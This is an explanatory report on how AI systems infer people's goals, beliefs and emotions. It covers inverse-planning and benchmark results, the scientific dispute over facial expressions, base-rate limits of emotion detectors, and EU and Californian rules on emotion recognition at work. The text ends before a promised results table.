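Researchers used to specify by hand which goals and beliefs a system should consider, so a program built for corridors did not work in a kitchen. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to suggest a few possible goals or beliefs and to estimate each probability required by Bayes' rule. The system starts with a simple model of the person and adds further mental states or earlier events if the answer remains uncertain.

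In one test story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor then makes a cappuccino with the milk in the jug. AutoToM's first model gave even odds on which milk she believed the jug held. After the system added her goal of making the drink with oat milk, the probability that she believed the jug held oat milk rose to 0.9.

AutoToM chooses between models by how certain their answers are, minus a penalty for complexity. This risks choosing a model whose answer is certain but wrong. AutoToM still did well on five benchmarks of questions about what characters believe, want or will do. Qian, Liu and Ji later used the same benchmarks to test UserHarness, a method described below. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

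| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 77 | 82 | 44 | 64 | 50 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking alone | 78 | 83 | 54 | 83 | 74 | 74 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88 | 87 | 83 | 81 | 73 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 80 | 87 | 49 | 76 | 72 | 73 |
| UserHarness with GPT-5.4 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 87 | 96 |
| UserHarness, rules only | 100 | 7 | 91 | 94 | 86 | 76 |

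About 70% of AutoToM's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the best of the other general models in that study, comes from the MMToM-QA benchmark, in which a person searches a home for an object. On MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM, Gemini scored slightly higher.

Zhang and colleagues also compared AutoToM's probabilities with the judgements of people who had watched a figure move around a grid. When the figure could see the whole grid, AutoToM's correlation with human judgements of its goal was 0.93, but a reasoning model, o3-mini, reached 0.97 without explicit inverse planning. When the figure could see only part of the grid, AutoToM's correlation was 0.88 for what the figure wanted and 0.73 for what it believed, compared with 0.52 and 0.03 for o3-mini. Explicit inverse planning thus helped most when the observer had to infer beliefs and desires together.

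Inferring a goal early enough to help is harder than answering a question about it afterwards. In a simulated home, a helper watched another agent do chores such as setting a table, and fetched things it expected the agent to need. When the helper used AutoToM to infer the agent's goals, the agent finished 27.7% faster. When it used GPT-4o, the agent finished 6.8% faster. Guessing goals at random did almost as well, at 6.3%, but slowed the agent down in half the episodes.

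### Training a model to infer goals

AutoToM needs many calls to a language model for each inference. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to do the job in a single pass. Nobody has to label the training data with people's true goals, which would be expensive and often impossible. The model watches some behaviour, lists several possible goals and gives each a probability, q. It then receives the reward

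Σ q × [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − Σ q × log q

The first sum is high when the model favours plausible goals that explain the actions. The second part is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly across the goals. Their total is highest when the model's probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. In the corridor example, after one step left with β = 1, a model that gives the kitchen a probability of 0.88 scores −0.69, one that is certain of the kitchen scores −0.82, and one that stays at 0.5 scores −1.13.

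In a simulated home, a helper using a MindZero model with four billion parameters sped up the main agent by 19.1%, compared with 2.3% for the same model before training, 9.4% for GPT-5.2 and 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. The speedup fell to 10.3% when the model could suggest only one goal at a time, and to 5.2% without the reward for spreading its guesses across several goals. A helper that commits to one goal too early wastes time fetching the wrong things. Zhang and colleagues left AutoToM out of their assistance tests because it was too slow, so these figures don't show whether MindZero is better than AutoToM.

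Twelve people also tried the helper, each controlling the main agent in four household tasks. MindZero made them 19.7% faster and Gemini 3 Flash 23.4% faster. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real one. The result shows that a small model trained on simulated behaviour can help real people, and that a good general model can do about as well without special training.

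### Tracking what each person has seen

Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) took a different approach in *UserHarness*, which needs no training. A language model given a whole story has information that the characters lack, and may answer from that information instead of from what the characters know. UserHarness makes the model record, step by step, what has happened, what each character could observe, what they therefore believe and what they do next. Fixed rules govern the updates. For example, if a character is out of the room when someone moves the keys, the character's belief about where the keys are stays the same.

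UserHarness averaged 95.9% with its best model, Claude Opus, and raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 51% to 92%. Comparing UserHarness with AutoToM, which scored 82%, is unfair because that result used the older GPT-4o. Still, UserHarness's success with small models suggests that the method accounts for much of the gain.

Qian and colleagues also tested the benchmarks themselves by removing the language model and answering the questions with hand-written rules, which they had refined using the test questions but not the answers. The rules averaged 93% on four of the benchmarks but failed almost completely on the fifth, BigToM, whose stories are more varied. Because a few rules about who was in which room can score this well, high scores on those four benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a system would infer a real user's goals.

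### Users who are mistaken about their situation

*Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2026) introduces SynchToM, a benchmark built around users whose requests rest on a false belief. In one case, a home cook making Chinese hot pot is trying to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water because he thinks it works like a stock cube. InternLM, a small model, understood the request but missed the mistake behind it, and suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste dissolve. GPT-5 told him that the paste is a dipping sauce.

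Ruan and colleagues describe such users with a version of the Boltzmann rule in which people choose the actions that would be best if their beliefs were true. For example, stirring harder makes sense to someone who believes a stock cube isn't dissolving. The system has to find the belief that would make the user's actions sensible, then compare that belief with the facts.

The benchmark has 390 cases in software, education, culture and personal preferences. Ruan and colleagues scored eleven models out of 100 on how well they explained the user's mistake, described the user and solved the problem. Seeing what the user had already tried greatly improved the models' solutions. In software, GPT-5's score for solutions rose from 40 to 69 when it saw ten turns of the user's activity, but its score for identifying the mistaken belief barely changed, from 68 to 70. So a system can get better at solving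 users' problems without getting much better at understanding their mistakes. Understanding the user does still help, since the three models tested further found better solutions when given the user's true belief and profile, and worse ones when given another user's.

Language models wrote much of the benchmark, checked it and graded the answers, so its scores may favour explanations that language models rate as plausible. The main grader, Qwen3-32B, was also one of the models under test. Its scores for solutions matched GPT-5.2's exactly only half the time, but were within a point in 88% of cases.

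### Inferring or asking

A system that is unsure of a user's goal can also ask. With the numbers from the kettle example, it should act without asking only if it is more than 90% sure. In the corridor, with β = 1, it should ask after one step to the left, when it is 88% sure, but act after two. With β = 0.2, it would need to see six steps to the left before acting. If nothing is urgent, watching a little longer may be better than asking.

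The system can also combine an answer with what it has seen. Suppose it estimates an 88% probability that the woman wants the kitchen, and people answer such questions correctly 85% of the time. If she says "the kitchen", it should raise its estimate to 98%. If she says "the front door", it should lower its estimate to 57%. The kitchen is then only slightly more likely, so the system should check again.

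Clarifying questions work less well when the user is mistaken. Ruan and colleagues point out that research on them usually treats what users say as incomplete but reliable. If a system asks the cook what he wants, he will truthfully say he wants the paste to dissolve. The system would learn more by asking what dish he is making, but it would ask that only if it already suspected a mistake.

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, constantly face this choice because developers often don't say everything they want. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent a partner that models the developer. The partner reads records of earlier sessions, summarises the developer's habits and preferences, and advises the coding agent when asked.

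Zhou and colleagues tested the agent and its partner on 500 real software problems that they had rewritten as vague requests. A language model played the developer, using one of 15 profiles drawn from real sessions. Some of these developers would answer only one question, and might refuse to reply if the agent asked too many. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent with a partner solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary agent. The gap was much smaller, at 63.4% to 51.9%, on another benchmark that had no earlier sessions to learn from and whose simulated users all behaved alike.

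Both agents could ask questions and were told to do so when uncertain, so comparing them does not show whether inferring works better than asking. The earlier sessions were about other work and probably contained few of the technical details missing from the requests. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the partner using what it inferred about each developer to ask better questions, in a way that suited them. One simulated developer praised the agent for asking for all the key details at the start.

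Simulated developers can be more knowledgeable and more willing to comply than real ones, so Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% with changes. Because there was no control group, the study can't show whether the system helped them work faster or write better code. In a sample of 50 suggestions, the system typically stated 90–95% confidence in the successful ones and often stated lower confidence, such as 70%, in the failures. If that pattern holds more widely, a coding agent could act on its confident inferences and ask about the rest.

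## Recognising emotions from faces, voices and words

Goal inference works because people usually act in ways that serve their goals. Emotion recognition relies instead on a link between what people feel and what shows in their faces, voices and words. Psychologists disagree about how strong that link is, and therefore about what an emotion recognition system's output means.

### From a recording to an emotion

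Suppose a phone company wants software that detects angry callers. The software starts with a signal, in this case a sound recording. It then computes features from the signal. These are measurements that tend to vary with emotion, such as the pitch, loudness and speed of the caller's speech. A classifier turns the features into an output such as "anger, 80%".

To analyse faces, researchers often use the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression down into small muscle movements, such as raising the inner ends of the eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the lips. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), researchers used a neural network to rate 36 facial actions once a second in 45,231 videos of people's reactions, then averaged the ratings over each video. Sampling and averaging lose information. If a man smiles for one second of a ten-second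 video, the average makes his smile look a tenth as strong, and a smile that falls between two sampled frames is missed.

Many systems combine several signals. They can classify each signal separately and then merge the results. For example, if the face gives a 70% probability of happiness and 30% of anger, and the voice gives 20% and 80%, the averages are 45% for happiness and 55% for anger, so the system outputs "anger" with low confidence. Systems can also merge the features before classifying them, which lets the classifier learn what combinations mean. A smile with a flat voice, for instance, might indicate sarcasm, which neither signal would reveal alone.

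Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, describe how these methods have changed over two decades. At first, engineers chose features by hand. Later, neural networks learned useful features from examples, but each system was still limited to certain inputs and kinds of output. The newest systems convert sound and images into a form that a language model can process together with text. A user can then ask in ordinary language for a label, a score or an explanation.

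Developers also have to choose a set of emotion labels. The most common list of named categories has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. A system that uses this list has to classify a caller's relief at getting her refund as "happiness", the only clearly pleasant category. Another list, which psychologists developed from people's reactions to pictures, has four pleasant categories (amusement, awe, contentment and excitement) and four unpleasant ones.

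Other systems rate emotions on scales, such as valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. Relaxation and excitement are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Anger and fear are harder to separate because both are unpleasant and highly activated, so some researchers add a scale for dominance, the sense of being in control. The distinction is useful to a support agent because a frightened caller may need reassurance more than a discount.

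### What the labels record

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so what it learns depends heavily on who supplied the labels. Wu and colleagues describe facial expression recognition as identifying observable expressions. The labels usually come from observers, who record what they think a face expresses. Other data sets record the emotion a picture evokes in viewers. Research on physiological signals, such as heart activity or sweating, comes closer to measuring felt emotion because its labels often come from participants' own reports.

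Suppose three people label a video of a customer who is furious but polite. Two choose "calm" and one chooses "annoyed", so the data set records her as calm. A system tested on this video is then marked right for answering "calm" and wrong for detecting her anger.

This can make accuracy figures misleading. Say that observers sort videos into "angry" and "not angry" and are right about what people felt 70% of the time, and that a system agrees with the observers 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the system is right about people's feelings in

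0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of the videos. The second term covers cases where the system disagrees with the observers and the observers are wrong. Its developers could still truthfully report 90% accuracy on their benchmark.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) write in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* that automatic emotion recognition from video, audio and text now matches human accuracy, even for natural recordings. Where observers supplied the correct answers, matching human accuracy means only that the system agrees with those observers about as often as another person would.

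Self-reports can also be wrong, because people may misremember what they felt or prefer not to admit it. Some researchers instead label people with the emotion that the experiment's material was meant to evoke. This is cruder, since someone bored by a sad film would be labelled "sad".

### Basic and constructed emotions

Charles Darwin proposed that some facial expressions are universal, and the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen began testing the idea systematically in the 1960s. In his theory of basic emotions, Ekman argued that anger, fear and a few others are distinct families of states that evolved to help people deal with recurring situations, such as threats. Each family has characteristic expressions, though its members can vary. The anger family, for instance, includes both annoyance and rage.

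Much of the evidence for this view comes from people's agreement about what faces express. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* (2023) cites a study in which people from 27 countries showed significant agreement in matching six expressions to six emotions.

*When You're Smiling* (2023) sets out the theory's explanation for why people don't always make the expected face. According to the theory, each emotion has a prototype, a core set of facial movements. People depart from it when they suppress their feelings or follow display rules, which are social norms about which emotions to show and when. On this account, an angry customer who stays polite would scowl if she were not holding it back. But this makes the theory harder to test, because a display rule can explain almost any missing expression.

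The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that such prototypes exist. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain creates emotions by using concepts learned from past experience to make sense of what is happening in the body and the surroundings. A racing heart might become part of fear on a cliff path and part of excitement at a concert. Anger is then a category whose instances vary. One angry person scowls, another cries, and another smiles while planning a complaint. Barrett accepts that emotions are real and that faces carry some information, but denies that an expression has the same emotional meaning for every person and in every situation.

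*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a third position, appraisal theory, which links parts of an expression to a person's separate judgements about an event, such as whether it is unexpected. In this theory, observers first infer these judgements and then name an emotion.

These theories have different implications for the design of an emotion detector. If Ekman is right, the main problem is to detect the underlying expression despite display rules. If Barrett is right, even a perfect measurement of the face would often not be enough to identify the emotion, and the system would also need information about the situation and the person. There would then be a theoretical reason, as well as a practical one, to train a separate model for each individual, as Picard suggested.

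### How much faces reveal

In 2019, Barrett and four other scientists, who had started with different views of emotion, reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked how reliably people make the expected expression when they feel an emotion, how specific the expression is to that emotion, and whether the findings generalise across cultures and situations. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than by chance, but not consistently enough for anyone to infer an emotion confidently from the face alone. In an interview with The Verge that year, Barrett said people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

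Low reliability causes a detector to miss cases of an emotion, and low specificity causes false alarms. If 200 of 1,000 video callers are angry and 30% of the angry ones scowl, a detector that relies on scowls finds 60 angry callers and misses 140. If 10% of the other 800 also scowl, perhaps because they are concentrating, the detector wrongly flags 80 people, and only 43% of those it flags are angry. If just 1% of the others scowl, that figure rises to 88%, but the detector still misses 140 angry callers.

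Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues replied to the review in the same issue of the journal. They agreed that six prototype faces capture little of how people express emotion, but concluded that researchers should study many more emotions, and the voice and body as well as the face. In 2021, Cowen, Keltner and others analysed six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that facial expressions are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the researchers did not know what the people in the videos felt.

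A 2024 study using 45,231 reaction videos asked people in North America, Europe and Japan to report their own emotions. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between the emotions people reported.

Other results support Barrett. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) found little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania perceive emotions in faces in the supposedly universal way. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that evoked 13 categories of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Observers judged the faces differently when they also saw the scenarios.

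Barrett co-wrote both studies, and Cowen and Keltner co-wrote the large video studies, so each side has produced much of its own best evidence. The findings are more compatible than the theories, because a weak tendency can show up clearly in the average of 45,231 reactions and still reveal little about one face. A film studio that wants to know which scenes amused a large audience can therefore rely on facial data far more safely than a manager who wants to know whether one employee is angry. The theoretical dispute continues, and Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) argue in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* that researchers should pay more attention to genuine movements of the whole body in context.

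### Systems that use language models

In principle, language models suit the kind of recognition Barrett's theory requires, because they can use what a person said and what was happening as well as the person's face. A shout at a football match means something different from a shout during a complaint about a bill. Wu and colleagues report that methods built on language models now perform about as well as specialised emotion recognition systems and handle a wider range of tasks, but the researchers still list variation between people and contexts among the field's central challenges.

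A model that performs as well as a specialised system also has the same problem with labels. If it learns from observers' judgements of faces and voices, it tends to reproduce those judgements, including the mistakes that observers share. A fluent explanation, such as "her tight lips suggest suppressed anger", may make a doubtful inference more persuasive without making it more accurate.

*Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard on written descriptions of emotion. Test-takers describe how they and someone else would feel in various scenarios. Both chatbots scored 97, far above the averages of about 56 for French men and 59 for French women. But the test rewards detailed and nuanced descriptions, which favours fluent writers.

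Schlegel and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, which are less open to this objection. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave five tests of emotional intelligence to six models, ten times each. The table compares the models' average percentage scores with those of the people in the original validation studies, many of whom were students.

| Test | Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
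| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in an upsetting situation | 52 | 78 |
| STEU | Identify what someone probably feels, or what caused it | 60 | 78 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Identify two emotions in a longer story | 67 | 85 |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts for managing one's own emotions at work | 56 | 86 |
| GECo Management | Choose how to respond to a colleague's or client's emotions | 45 | 75 |

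Overall, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. This appears to be the study of emotional intelligence that Broady and colleagues cite. The six models' averages ranged from 76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 84% for ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. All six are old by December 2026 standards.

The models did not get these scores just by being sympathetic. In one GECo Management question, a colleague who has just been dismissed starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. The options range from cancelling the meeting to telling him the meeting is too important to miss. Across the 20 questions, five styles of response, including accommodation, compromise and avoidance, are each correct four times, so someone who always accommodated the other person would score 20%.

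Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results either. The full questions for three of the tests are online, so the models may have been trained on them. But the models did at least as well on GECo Regulation, whose questions are under copyright and harder to find.

However, the tests leave out much of what recognising an emotion involves. In one GEMOK-Blends question, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band, her heart beats faster when the singer appears, and she wishes the moment would last for ever. Like other written tests, GEMOK-Blends supplies the relevant facts, even the faster heartbeat, which a friend standing next to Rachel couldn't see. The GECo has a subtest on recognising emotions from non-verbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues didn't use it.

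Rachel is also fictional, so she has no real emotion to check an answer against. Experts decided which STEM answers were correct, while the correct STEU answers come from appraisal theory. A high score therefore shows that a model can identify what psychologists expect people to feel. That is useful, but real people often feel something else, like Picard's lottery winner who walks in looking distraught.

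Multiple-choice questions also don't require a model to carry out the response it chooses. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that a model could apply its knowledge of emotions more consistently than people, who get tired or distracted. That is plausible, but separate questions can't show how a model would behave an hour into a conversation with someone who keeps changing the subject.

They also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests, and 467 people took both an original and a new version. The average scores were almost identical, at 62% and 63%, but scores on some individual tests differed widely, in both directions. People scored 93% on the new STEM questions, compared with 69% on the originals, but 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68% on the original. ChatGPT-4 could write believable emotional scenarios, but was much worse at controlling how hard they were.

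### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector of felt emotions can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an employer uses one to look for distress among 1,000 staff, of whom 5% are distressed, and it is right 90% of the time for both distressed and calm staff.

The system flags 45 of the 50 distressed people and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 calm people, so only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct. The calm group is so large that a 10% error rate produces more false alarms than there are distressed people.

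This is Bayes' rule again. If b is the proportion of people who are distressed, s is the probability that the detector flags a distressed person and f is the probability that it flags a calm one, the proportion of alarms that are correct is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The next table gives this proportion for different detectors and workplaces.

| Detector | 5% distressed | 20% distressed | 50% distressed |
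|---|---|---|---|
| Right for 90% of distressed and 90% of calm staff | 32% | 69% | 90% |
| Right for 99% of distressed and 90% of calm staff | 34% | 71% | 91% |
| Right for 90% of distressed and 99% of calm staff | 83% | 96% | 99% |

The last column shows how a test can mislead a buyer. If the developers test the detector on equal numbers of distressed and calm people, 90% of its alarms will be correct, but this share will fall to 32% when someone uses it in an ordinary office, where few people are distressed. When distress is rare, reducing false alarms about calm people also raises this share far more than detecting more of the distressed people does.

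Overall accuracy is a poor guide here too. The detector labels 90% of staff correctly, but a program that labelled everyone calm would be correct for 95% of them while missing everyone who wasn't calm.

Running the detector again on the 140 people it flagged can help the employer. If the errors are independent, the second run flags about 40 of the distressed people and 10 of the calm ones, so 81% of the second alarms are correct. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a calm man whose face looks stern at rest may trigger an alarm every time.

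Repeated monitoring also exposes more people to mistakes. If each weekly check has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a calm employee, and the errors are independent, that employee has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks. The consequences depend on how the employer responds. An unneeded offer of a chat does little harm, but a note in someone's personnel file could affect a promotion.

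### The EU's ban at work and in education

In the European Union, employers generally can't use such a detector on their staff's faces or voices. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*.

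The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* traces the ban to two concerns. Employees and students are in a weak position to object to monitoring. The Act's preamble also cites doubts about the science, namely these systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and her co-authors identified the same weaknesses in 2019.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the ban. They don't bind the courts, but they are the best available guide to individual cases:

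| Use of AI | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Judging a job applicant's enthusiasm from her face | Banned, because hiring counts as part of the workplace |
| Monitoring employees' voices for stress or burnout | Banned, because the medical exception doesn't cover general well-being |
| Inferring a patient's emotions with a certified medical device, as part of therapy | Allowed under the medical exception |
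| Detecting that a pilot is tired | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Inferring customers' anger from their voices in a call centre | Outside the ban, because customers are not employees |
| Inferring an employee's emotions from what she writes | Outside the ban, because written text is not biometric data |

The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property or preventing fraud.

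Call centres are a difficult case because a microphone picks up both the customer and the employee. The guidelines require that a system used on customers does not track employees and has sufficient safeguards, but they give little detail on how to ensure this. It is also unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool that also labels speakers' moods.

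It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes systems that infer intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. A system that predicted from an employee's face that she was about to resign might therefore fall outside the ban. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too.

Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition from biometric data as a high-risk use, legal but subject to extra duties. As of December 2026, those duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments left the ban in force.

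### The gap for written text

Text is excluded because the Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data. Biometric data is personal data, such as a facial image, obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban does not repeat this requirement, but the Commission interprets the ban as including it.

The way a person types is a behavioural characteristic, and HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers inferring emotions from keystrokes. An employer's chatbot is therefore not allowed to infer that an employee is upset from the rhythm of her typing, but it can apparently infer this from the sentence "I can't cope with this any more", which is probably much better evidence. If she speaks to the chatbot instead, the ban also covers inferring her emotions from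 her tone of voice.

This makes some sense if the law is mainly aimed at unreliable inference from bodies, since people control what they write more than how their faces move. It makes less sense if the law is aimed at the power employers gain by knowing how their staff feel, because an employer could get much of that power without a camera by having a language model read every message employees send.

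The definition of biometric data is open to challenge. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The Commission uses the AI Act's broader definition, although the Act's preamble refers readers to the GDPR's. If a court preferred the GDPR's definition, a system that analysed faces but could not identify anyone might also fall outside the ban.

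On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1883, which bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. According to the text of the law on GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), these tools include any system that collects employees' communications, so the law is not limited to biometric data. It allows penalties of up to $500 per violation and exempts some aerospace, defence and national security work. It specifies no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most Californian laws signed in 2026.

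The law may still be difficult to apply to chatbots. A program that scores employees' messages for anger and reports the results to managers seems clearly illegal. An office assistant that responds more gently to a frustrated message has arguably inferred an emotional state too, though the employer may not have intended this. The legal text does not make clear whether this counts as using the assistant to recognise emotions.

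Data protection law still restricts what employers in the EU can do with text. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees on recorded calls. The authority treated the information from their voices as ordinary personal data, which also includes an employee's messages.

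## Whether language models have a theory of mind

An employee who writes "I can't cope with this any more" has beliefs as well as feelings. She may think that nobody has noticed her workload, and that belief would partly determine what she does next. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute such beliefs and feelings to others. The OECD wrote in 2025 that AI lacks it, although language models had already matched people on several standard tests. People disagree about whether models have this ability partly because they define it differently.

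### Four definitions

A customer's refund went through this morning, but the notice went to her old email address. What would a language model have to do in this case to show that it has a theory of mind?

On the loosest definition, a language model has a theory of mind if it passes the tests that psychologists give to people, such as saying whether a character in a story knows about a refund. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) treats a system that acts as if it has the skill as having it for practical purposes. A system that fails when someone rewords the story doesn't meet this standard, because it isn't acting as if it has the skill.

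Other researchers want the model to keep track of what each person knows and believes. For example, a customer might think money is missing when the company's agent knows that it isn't, and she probably assumes that the agent agrees with her. A model could answer one question about her beliefs correctly and still be wrong about what else she or the agent believes.

A stricter definition of theory of mind requires a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. A system with such a model can use a customer's false belief to predict that she will dispute a charge. It can also see a customer dispute a charge and infer a belief that would explain it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) contrasts this causal theory of mind with an associative one, which is a learnt link between behaviour and cues about mental states.

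One can also require the system to use its model unprompted whenever that would help. An assistant drafting a reply to the customer should then mention that the money has arrived and where the notice went, even if nobody has asked what she believes.

### A false-belief test and a small alteration

Suppose Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and he can't see inside. What does he think is in the bag? The correct answer is chocolate.

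The test-taker has to set aside its own knowledge of the popcorn. But a good test must also rule out simpler ways of reaching the right answer, and a system could pass this one just by repeating the label.

Now make the bag transparent and leave the rest of the story alone. Sam can see the popcorn, so the answer changes.

| Way of answering | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is in the bag | Popcorn (wrong) | Popcorn (right) |
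| Repeat the label | Chocolate (right) | Chocolate (wrong) |
| Work out what Sam could see | Chocolate (right) | Popcorn (right) |

Only someone who works out what Sam could see gets both versions right.

In 2023, Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks for his study, so that models could not have memorised them, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to the tasks, such as making an opaque bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test and failed the altered one.

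Later models still failed altered tests. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, cite a 2025 study that searched for stories that models would find hard. On those stories, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama 3.1 70B's to 0%. They also note that adults sometimes fail altered tests, so failure alone doesn't distinguish models from people.

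Ullman's stories are public and may be in training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones based on the same principles. They found that reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, were less affected by the alterations and by changes of wording. They think these models find the right answer more reliably but don't reason about minds in a new way. Ullman's objection is therefore much weaker against current models than it was against GPT-3.5.

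### Broader tests from 2025 and 2026

False-belief stories cover a small part of theory of mind. For *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted or devised 46 kinds of test and gave them to 22 models. The tests contain more than 8,000 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. Llama 2 models from 2023 averaged between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%.

Models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language, mostly scoring between 80% and 95%. They did worst on questions about what another person can perceive, with a median of about 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The models therefore probably favoured a particular wrong answer, perhaps one that described the scene from the wrong viewpoint.

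GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a test about hidden emotions but 62% on one about whether a person who has seen something knows it. Children master the second skill before the first. Tong and colleagues suggest that models learn from text how people talk about feelings, but lack the experience of seeing and moving around that children start with.

This explanation is plausible, but the test has several weaknesses:

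- It has no proper human baseline. The researchers report how often two annotators agreed, which was 100% on the perception questions, but agreement is not the same as accuracy.
- The models had to reply with a letter alone, which may have hurt those that do better when they reason in writing first.
- GPT-5.1 wrote many of the scenes, though people checked them.

### Listing each person's beliefs

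*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of who knows what. In the paper's example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but give the wrong answer about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob didn't see the move, so he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box.

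They gave models 895 short stories and asked for a list of every relevant belief, including beliefs about beliefs. The score, called F1, combines the share of listed beliefs that are correct with the share of the reference list that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model lists 20 beliefs and 12 of them match a reference list of 30, its precision is 60%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 48%.

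Of nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at listing beliefs in the stories, with an F1 of 62%. It answered 81% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Models that are good at one task are not always good at the other. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last at answering questions.

In a separate task, models received the beliefs and had to label them, for example as true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall accuracy, 86%, and GPT-5 scored 83%. Both did much worse at labelling whether a belief was private, shared or public, scoring 71% and 67% respectively, which is a weakness if a model is needed to track who knows what.

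The F1 scores are uncertain because language models both wrote the reference lists and judged the matches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the lists, and its F1 was only 73% when Bawatneh and colleagues compared them with human lists for 21 stories. GPT-5 decided which beliefs matched. When Llama 3.3 70B did this instead, the scores of the models they rechecked rose by 14 to 19 points but their order hardly changed, so the ranking is more reliable than the figure of 62%.

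### Beliefs that change over time

People's thoughts and feelings change during real conversations. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynToM, a benchmark built from 1,100 short dramas, each with five connected scenes. In one drama, a hairdresser called Angela is concerned about a friend's unhappiness at work, and grows more worried when they meet again. Some of the benchmark's 78,100 questions are about a character's state of mind in one scene, while others are about how or why it changed.

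Ten graduate students answered a sample of the questions and scored 77.7%. The best of ten models, GPT-4o, scored 64.0%, and the models on average scored 44.7 percentage points below the students. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of question.

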